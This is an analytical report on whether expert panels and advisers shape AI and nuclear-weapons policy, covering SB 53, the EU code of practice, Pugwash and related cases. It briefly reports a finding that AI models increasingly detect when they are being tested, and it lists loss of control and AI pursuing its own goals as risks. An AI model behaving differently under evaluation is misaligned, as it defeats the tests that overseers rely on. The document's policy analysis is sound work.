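An outside evaluator can test only what a company lets it see. Anthropic's new policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report. Anthropic has argued that too few established organisations exist to do more, though it is running trials of outside review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. They write that the company "will effectively be grading its own homework" in the meantime.

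An evaluator also depends on candid answers from the company's staff, and the company sets the rules on what staff may tell outsiders. Even an employee assigned to brief an evaluator can break those rules by saying too much, so employees who fear for their jobs will probably say less than they know.

Researchers know little about what happens to outside advice once it reaches a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of responsible practice has grown, and companies use more guidelines and toolkits, but staff often still lack the training and organisational support to apply them. Most of this research concerns topics such as fairness and transparency, so it is only indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk. It also relies heavily on interviews. Only two of the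 studies included a controlled experiment, so the field has almost nothing comparable to the trials on Brazilian mayors.

### Councils and trusts that companies set up

Some companies have appointed their own outside advisers. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. Its members included Joanna Bryson, a co-author of the *Malicious Use* report, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

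The council had no power to stop any product or project, even if all its members agreed, so its end caused Google only some embarrassment. Staff had more leverage. Their petition got Google to change course within days, which the eight advisers had no means of doing.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and over time a majority. Christiano, the main originator of the scaling-policy idea, was one of the first five trustees, so he helped to oversee the first company to adopt it. Under the 2026 policy, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those its competitors create.

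The Trust's publicly known decisions are appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Directors matter because a board can dismiss a chief executive, but appointing them doesn't show whether the trustees would resist a profitable release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees refused to approve a Risk Report and the company complied, outsiders would learn more about the Trust's independence than they can from its legal documents.

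### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans might be impossible to control and could end humanity. Critics say this warning backfired because some of the book's most powerful readers decided that they should build such a machine first, which added money and competitors to the race the book warned about.

There is excellent evidence that founders of AI companies read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book and gave money to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Both men helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. The University of Oxford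 submitted Musk's praise and the book's sales of 250,000 copies to research assessors as proof of its impact.

The evidence that the book changed their plans is weaker. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison fits the objection, since Leo Szilard's 1939 warning about a German atomic bomb helped to start the American bomb project. Altman's reasoning matches what the critics describe, but he didn't mention Bostrom. In 2023 he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for longer than Bostrom, with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

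Funding is a second link between outside research and AI companies. Oxford's case study reports that Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he came to take AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky then joined OpenAI's board. He later helped METR frame the idea of scaling policies, including the promise to pause, and then led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, which withdrew that promise.

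Safety research itself may have sped up AI development. Ough notes that Jan Leike, after working at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell, and every major one now depends on it.

Defenders of *Superintelligence* can argue that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that the book ensured that some of the people building it took the danger seriously. Demis Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it months before the book appeared. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods in 2012, and Google had ample commercial reasons to continue. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly over safety, published the first safety framework, which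 a company with no interest in such warnings would probably not have done.

This defence is weaker than it was before February 2026. Anthropic cited competition when it retreated from its pause promise, and a good part of that competition comes from companies founded by people worried about AI. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead. If all of them reason this way, their founders' concern does little to slow the race.

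Suppose, using invented numbers, that the book raised the chance that someone would found OpenAI by ten percentage points, and that OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by two years. The expected acceleration would then be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. This would have to be weighed against whatever the safety research and policies inspired by the book have achieved. The objection is strong if OpenAI's founding depended on the book and the field's progress depended on OpenAI, and weak if either did not. Nobody has a good estimate of either number.

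Letters and notes from 2014 and 2015 could improve the first, especially if they showed that Altman or Musk had planned a company before reading Bostrom, or had rejected the idea until they read him. Google's internal plans from before OpenAI's successes would help with the second by showing how soon the company meant to build and sell large language models without OpenAI as a rival.

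## When does an expert panel's advice on AI become law?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. In 2025 California and the European Union turned parts of such promises into legal duties, and in both places a small panel of experts contributed to the text or the ideas behind it. Other expert panels on AI have had support from more countries but have not led to any identifiable change in law.

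### California: a veto, a report and a second bill

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee these rules.

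Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that its rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science". That month he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for a report on how to proceed. Li had publicly opposed the bill in August, so Newsom had picked at least one adviser who was likely to agree with his veto.

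The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report set out principles and took no position on any bill. It had 23 authors, and two dozen outside experts reviewed a draft. The reviewers included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Miles Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI. More than 60 other people and organisations sent comments.

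Much of the argument came from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements that stressed doubt. Oil companies had predicted global warming accurately, but told the public that it was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that AI companies should disclose what they know about their products' dangers, but that disclosure is not enough without independent checks, an approach they called "trust but verify".

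Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law that September. The table compares it with the vetoed bill and the working group's advice.

| Matter | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (law, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required | Favoured publication | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Independent checks | Outside audits | Favoured, with legal protection for outside testers | No audits and no protection for testers; companies describe their use of outsiders |
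| Whistleblowers | Protected | Favoured protection, possibly for contractors too | Protects staff who handle safety risks, but not contractors |
| Reports of incidents | Required | Favoured a duty on developers, with voluntary reports from users | Required within 15 days; the public may also report |
| Who is covered | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Warned against relying on company size, or on computing power alone | 10²⁶ calculations; strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
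| Effects after release | Little | Favoured disclosure of how people use the models | Little beyond incident reports |
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | Yes | Not proposed | No |
| New state board | Yes | Not proposed | No |

The law follows the advice on disclosure and incident reports fairly closely, but leaves out most of the checking. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly outside audits, expressly to carry out the working group's recommendation. They would have started only in 2030, to give the new trade of AI auditing time to grow. By September they were gone. In a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the audits first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Other cuts included:

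- protection for contractors who report dangers
- the Attorney General's power to update which companies the law covers, which became a state department's yearly advice to the legislature
- public disclosure of the risks from models that companies use only internally, which became a confidential summary for the state's emergency office
- nine-tenths of the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million

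For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A less obvious cut concerned outside testers. The July version would have required companies to disclose how much time and access testers had before a model's release, and whether the company had limited what testers could say in public. The working group had asked for almost exactly this. The final text requires companies to disclose only the extent to which outsiders were involved.

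Some changes weakened the bill, but its definition of a catastrophe became broader. In July the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By September the threshold for deaths or serious injuries had dropped to 50.

Without audits, the state has few ways to find out whether a company follows its own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 is a new rule, the third of the four levels of result, but it's hard to say how much safer it makes people.

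### How much did the Californian panel decide?

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), so both steps came before the final report. The bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers, which Wiener had kept from SB 1047. He added the safety plans and incident reports in early July, three weeks after the report came out, and told the Assembly that he was drawing on the report's recommendations. In the findings at the start of the law, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature also credits the working group with sound principles.

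The dates are good evidence that the report prompted the July amendments, but weaker evidence that it supplied their content. SB 1047 had already included safety plans and incident reports, and most of the leading companies had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade associations opposed it or asked for changes. The provisions that survived were mostly ones that legislators had already drafted and leading companies were already following. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, correctly describes the law as adopting "key elements" of the report, but many of those elements were older than the report.

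New York is a rough comparison. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, on 12 June 2025, without a comparable panel and five days before the Californian report appeared. The governor signed it in December, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Legislators in both states were evidently willing to pass such bills without an expert report. Getting a governor's signature was harder, and California's governor had convened the panel himself.

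Newsom could hardly veto a bill that followed advice he had commissioned. He signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill and spoke of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Bommasani and colleagues had written in their report's introduction that California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The similar wording suggests that someone in the governor's office had read at least that part of the report.

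Yet the law still singles out the most expensive models, which was Newsom's original complaint about the bill he vetoed. It also adds a revenue test, though the working group had cautioned against tests based on company size because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models. If the focus on expensive models had been Newsom's main reason for the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53's lighter burden on companies probably mattered more. The evidence had also changed. By mid-2025, the companies themselves were reporting that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons.

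The panel therefore seems to have had little effect on the law's contents and more effect on whether California got a law so soon. Even the second effect is uncertain, since Newsom might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 anyway. The bill did lose some support as it grew. The Senate passed the early version 37 to 0 and the final one 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Europe's code of practice

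In Europe, experts themselves wrote the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail on how. The politicians who negotiated it left the details to the code, which was due by May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August, the European Commission could write its own binding rules.

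In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office named 13 independent experts, most of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on their drafts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the British technology department's only frontier AI researcher. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on company governance, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

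The drafts show how the treatment of severe risks changed:

- **November 2024:** The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.
- **March 2025:** The third draft made four compulsory: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this was not what they had agreed.
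- **July 2025:** The final code kept the four, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.

Every draft of the code included the dangers that the small groups study most, such as loss of control. Discrimination, which has a far longer record of actual harm, nearly dropped out. People who worry more about catastrophe will see this as good prioritizing, while critics will see the chairs' own interests in it. The drafts are consistent with both views, because companies also preferred a short list.

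The final code also goes further than SB 53 on independent checks. Companies that sign it must have outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. These exceptions are wide, but the code still imposes a real obligation on a point the Californians conceded entirely.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it another way. The duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable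 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined far more under the Act than under California's law.

The chairs had more control over wording than the Californian panel did, and their text took effect almost as written. But politicians had already decided that there would be a code and roughly what it would cover. If these 13 people had declined, the Commission would have found others. The difference they made was in details such as the outside tests and the place of loss of control on the list. Measuring that difference would require knowing what the next 13 candidates thought about those points.

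### Two panels that draft no rules

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the safeguards work, but neither full edition recommends a law. Governments commissioned it at the British AI summit in November 2023, and Bengio leads it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, involved 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The second involved more than a hundred experts and came out in February 2026, just before a summit in India. One of its findings was that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes tests before release less reliable.

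In California, however, Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the 2025 edition. Both of the Assembly committee's analyses of SB 53 then quoted the edition's description of an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting too long for proof is dangerous (as the UN panel also said later) but acting early risks adopting measures that prove useless or unnecessary. This gave legislators a respectable reason to act on dangers that had not yet done visible harm. It was only a quotation in a briefing paper, and Wiener had been pressing for a law since before the report existed. But it shows that an assessment can reach lawmakers without making any recommendation, as long as someone else is ready to use it.

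The Paris summit that received the 2025 edition that February is a less encouraging case. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The report had a deadline and the backing of 30 governments, but the American administration, its most important reader, had changed since they commissioned it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar role. The General Assembly asked it for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe any. No government decision is yet known to rest clearly on the panel's work or on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel's preliminary report is only a few months old, so it is too early to draw conclusions about it. Even SB 53, a quick case, became law eight months after the report its supporters quoted.

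The same people appear on several of these bodies. Bommasani worked on the Californian report, the European code and the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Bengio led the international report, chaired a group in Europe and reviewed the Californian draft. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, was also an author of the international report. This overlap helps ideas spread, much as Haas's account of epistemic communities would predict. But when one panel cites another, the agreement comes partly from the same few people, and officials may think the consensus is broader than it is.

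### What the other American states wrote

Most expert advice to American states is quite unlike the Californian report. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for official AI committees in all 50 states. They found 31, of which 18 had published a report. They scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education, from zero (no mention) to two (substantial discussion). They also counted which risks each report mentioned and compared the results with a catalogue of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly academic.

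The committees discussed benefits more fully than risks. In agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. They differed most from the academics on catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Academic documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
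| AI that works worse for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

(In their text, Migineishvili and colleagues give 13 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, but with 18 reports only the 16 per cent in their table is plausible. It corresponds to three reports.)

They mainly criticize the committees for treating risks as isolated. A committee would recommend testing a biased model, for example, but not ask whether the policing or housing data behind it reflect a deeper inequality that no test can remove. This approach also matters for catastrophic risk, which may come from several companies racing each other rather than from a fault in one product. Only 5 per cent of the state reports mentioned this kind of competition.

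The comparison is not quite fair to the committees, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The catalogue draws on documents chosen because they list risks, while many of the committees were asked how state agencies could use AI. Someone advising Oklahoma on chatbots for public services has little reason to discuss loss of control. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, and most came out before the companies' own warnings about weapons. The sample also omits the work of Newsom's group, the most influential state panel. The Californian entry is instead a 2023 report on generative AI.

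The study is more useful as evidence about the quality of the advice. Many committees never defined AI, and they often recommended more deliberation, more data or another committee. One told its state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without specifying any, which gave legislators nothing specific to put in a bill. Industry was also well represented. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and only three from civic groups.

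Migineishvili and colleagues cite an earlier finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, but states keen to regulate AI are also more likely to set up committees.

### Should a research conference state the consensus?

On all these panels, a few experts represent the rest. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes asking the whole field instead. NeurIPS is the largest and best-known AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani argues that many bodies produce evidence on AI and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but there is no established process for working out what scientists agree on.

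The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and balance. The authors reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote, and use fixed terms for likelihood where they remain unsure. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Governments find it awkward to dispute the findings later because they have already approved them.

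Bommasani suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a special track for policy papers, and debates with opinion surveys before and after. The first two topics would be which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to decide which models a law should cover. Both are practical questions. The AI Act requires companies to use tests that reflect "the state of the art", and someone has to decide which tests qualify. Officials who already have to enforce that rule could use an agreed list directly.

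Bommasani expects two objections. The first is that policy is not the conference's job. He replies that its scope has always grown, that it already accepts papers on policy, and that he has picked questions that depend on expertise rather than ideology. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others see it as a normal technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed sharply at first, and that people with opposing views can still agree on how to measure things.

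This answer works for testing methods but less well for catastrophic risk. Bommasani concedes that the IPCC's search for agreement may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A statement that everyone at NeurIPS could sign might leave out the dangers that the small groups care about, and officials could then take the omission as reassurance. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry for money and attendance. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, as they do in peer review, but a company has more at stake in a law than in a paper.

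A more practical difficulty is that no government has asked NeurIPS for anything, whereas the IPCC's member governments asked for its reports and agreed to approve them.

### What the adopted advice had in common

| Body | Who asked for it | Could they make the rule? | Legal text ready? | Result in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian working group | Governor | Yes, with the legislature | Yes, mostly from the vetoed bill | SB 53 |
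| EU code chairs | European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, written by the chairs | Code in use |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at a summit | Only each in its own country | No | Quoted in Californian analyses |
| UN panel | General Assembly | Not binding on companies | No | None known |
| State AI committees | Governors and legislatures | Yes | Seldom | Some laws, but the link is unclear |

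All of these bodies were officially commissioned, so a commission alone can't explain why some advice became law. It seems to matter more that the person asking for the advice can make the rule. Even that is not enough, because the state committees advised people with the power to legislate but gave them little they could use. In both successes, someone had detailed text ready, though it didn't have to be the panel. In California it was Wiener, and three advocacy groups sponsored the bill.

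Deadlines are common too, and the European chairs missed theirs by two months without much harm. A deadline probably helps when missing it has consequences. Companies that disliked the European code knew that the Commission could replace it with binding rules, and Wiener knew that if SB 53 failed in September, he would have to wait until the next year.

Five cases are too few to tell whether these features mattered or whether the successful panels were simply advising people who had already decided to act. Newsom had promised "proactive guardrails" in his veto message, and the EU had already passed its Act. Officials who intend to regulate are more likely both to give experts a definite task and to adopt the result. In that case, the panel may affect a law's timing and details without being the reason it exists.

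Advice that companies dislike can fail to become law even when it has a powerful sponsor, a drafted text and a tight legislative schedule. In California, the governor's own panel had favoured independent checks, a committee had drafted an audit clause, and the bill was weeks from passing when legislators removed the clause.

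## What did small groups of scientists achieve on nuclear weapons?

Most of the AI cases are too recent for archives or memoirs to show who persuaded whom, but scientists have advised governments on nuclear weapons since 1939, and historians have had decades to compare the scientists' claims with the documents. The physicist Leo Szilard had both a success and a failure within six years.

### Szilard's two warnings

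In the summer of 1939 Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. With the help of two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he prepared a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter in person on 11 October. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days, and it approved $6,000 for experiments.

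Szilard's famous letter to Roosevelt may not have been decisive in starting the bomb programme. The committee Roosevelt set up in response moved slowly, and he approved a much larger effort only in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The British work had begun with a memorandum by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, so a handful of physicists clearly did a great deal to start the programme.

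By 1945 Szilard was working for that programme in Chicago. His laboratory had solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to think about the world after the war, according to the CERN Courier. Szilard sat on a seven-member committee led by the chemist and physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The committee expected such an attack to start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first.

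The Franck Report, dated 11 June, came too late to change the plan to use the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the Chicago scientists began work after hearing on 2 June that the Interim Committee, the officials and scientists advising on the bomb, had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Later in June, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The surviving copy of the report comes from the files of two aides to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so it did reach his office.

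Szilard was involved both times, so his talent can't explain the difference in outcome. In 1939 Sachs could speak to the president directly, nobody in Washington had a position to defend, and the letter asked for very little. It also concerned Germany, which had just started a war. In 1945 Franck's committee had to go through the officials whose plan it opposed, and it asked them to hold back a weapon that had cost about $2 billion and might end the war. Because the report was secret, the committee couldn't appeal to Congress or the newspapers.

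The successful warning may also have done more harm than good. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the German danger partly excused it. Critics similarly charge that people who warned about AI encouraged others to build it.

### Who met at Pugwash

Eugene Rabinowitch, another member of Franck's committee, helped lead a longer attempt to influence governments. It grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which urged scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. A year earlier, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton.

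Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how a committee of five, later nine, chose the conferences' topics and invited people as individuals. Participants talked in private, then published a statement of their main conclusions. By 1962 a single meeting had 175 participants, but the committee remained small and had little money. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the bomb project on moral grounds, ran it from London.

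Governments on both sides distrusted the conferences at first. American critics called them a Communist front. The Soviet government hoped to use them for propaganda, so it chose its delegates and tried to control what they said. China sent scientists partly to hide its own nuclear ambitions, according to research by Gordon Barrett. It withdrew in 1964, the year it tested a bomb.

During the 1960s officials came to see the meetings as useful. A scientist could suggest an idea without committing anyone, and a government that disliked the reaction could disown the idea. Rotblat wrote in 1967 that ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". Diplomats call such unofficial talks "track II" diplomacy.

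Officials also accepted the meetings more readily because they were close to many of the participants. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of this research, the historian John Krige rejects the idea that only the Communist delegates spoke for their governments. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions because he already shared the views under discussion in Washington. In the early 1960s the State Department even forbade some official advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

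Pugwash became more useful to the superpowers partly by giving up, for the time being, the demand to abolish nuclear weapons, which neither would accept. Japanese participants wanted abolition, and some thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the manifesto. The Americans and Russians, however, had come to take such deterrence as their starting point.

### The test ban of 1963

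In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. British Pugwash (2025) claims some of the credit. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record tremors to help reveal secret underground tests. The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered that December to accept three automatic stations of this kind on Soviet territory.

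Pugwash's best-known contribution to the negotiations addressed how to detect small underground explosions, but the treaty didn't need it. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth explains that the two sides couldn't agree on a method, so they settled for a treaty that didn't cover underground tests.

There is a stronger case that scientists made the public want a test ban. Rotblat calculated that the American government was greatly understating the radioactivity from its tests, and press coverage of his finding increased public anger. In two weeks in 1957, Pauling collected signatures from 2,000 American scientists against testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) writes that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is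 engaged, and gives the 1963 treaty as one example.

Public alarm doesn't explain the treaty's date, because the powers went on testing for nine years after the fishing boat accident. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg for a political explanation. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and a treaty against atmospheric tests would make one much harder to develop. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to leave West Berlin alone. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded Khrushchev to stop seeking confrontation, and the treaty became part of an unspoken bargain over Germany.

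People other than scientists mattered too. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace campaigner, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins then helped write the Kennedy speech that opened the way to negotiations. With so many people and interests pushing for a treaty, Pugwash probably made little difference to whether there was one.

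The treaty ended a source of radioactive pollution, apart from later French and Chinese tests, but it did not stop the arms race. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that it might even increase the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground.

### The treaty of 1972 on missile defences

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles. The American scientists argued that such defences could encourage a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one side fires everything, 800 get through. But if the other side strikes first and destroys 800 of them on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 200, so each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Even without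 a crisis, each side can cancel the other's defence by building 200 more warheads.

Two political scientists credit experts with spreading this argument. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces it to an American epistemic community, in Haas's sense, made up of several factions that disagreed about a good deal but shared common ground against their rivals. The American government adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, who worked in Moscow's archives for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that Pugwash scientists were important in persuading the Soviet side.

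*Unarmed Forces* is the main source for Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 study that checks each step of this argument. The evidence gets weaker as the argument gets closer to the decision:

1. **American scientists persuaded Soviet ones.** The evidence for this is strong. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. An article by von Hippel from 1989 confirms that Americans proposed a treaty in such conversations in 1964.
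2. **The Soviet scientists would not have changed their minds otherwise.** This is likely, since the alternative was to read American articles written from an American point of view. But a few Soviet critics of missile defence had never attended Pugwash.
3. **They persuaded their leaders.** The scientists had excellent connections, and Soviet officials attended a related meeting in December 1967. There is very little record of what the scientists told the leaders.
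4. **The leaders signed for that reason.** They may simply have concluded that missile defences didn't work and that giving them up would cost nothing.

The scientists' arguments were crucial if the leaders still had hopes for the technology, but if the leaders had lost faith in it, they would have agreed to a limit anyway. Rani considers these two cases about equally likely, yet concludes that such talks can have "very large effects". A reader pointed out the tension between these judgements. The first is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

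In June 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, still rejected the American case against missile defences when he met President Johnson in New Jersey. A year later his government agreed to talks. The timing is consistent with the scientists having helped to change his mind, but McNamara had made much the same argument to Kosygin in person, so Soviet leaders could have heard it from American officials without Pugwash.

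Historians who stress politics look at Washington as well as Moscow. Cameron's *Double Game*, which uses declassified conversations between three presidents and their advisers, argues that Richard Nixon accepted the treaty reluctantly. He believed that the United States needed a nuclear edge, but public and congressional opinion had turned against missile defence in 1969. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, argues that the treaty succeeded because it satisfied some supporters who wanted disarmament, others who wanted stability, and others who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union.

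Based on these accounts, Pugwash may have made it easier for the Soviet Union to agree to the treaty, but the treaty is unlikely to have depended on the conferences. Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, since neither country was about to build a defence against a full attack and the Soviet arsenal kept growing. The treaty probably helped mainly by improving relations and making later agreements easier. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

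Rani chose Pugwash partly because it is a famous success, so it suggests what unofficial talks can achieve at their best rather than what they usually achieve.

### JASON and the end of testing

JASON's members work for the government they advise, usually in secret. The group began in 1960, when physicists offered to spend part of their summers on defence problems. It has had about 30 to 60 members, most of them university professors with security clearances. Existing members choose new ones.

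An agency that wants advice proposes a question and pays for the study, but JASON can decline. If it accepts, a small team hears classified briefings, does its own calculations and writes a report, mostly during several weeks together in California. MITRE, a non-profit company, handles the contracts. A June 2019 contract for three studies over eight months cost $5 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

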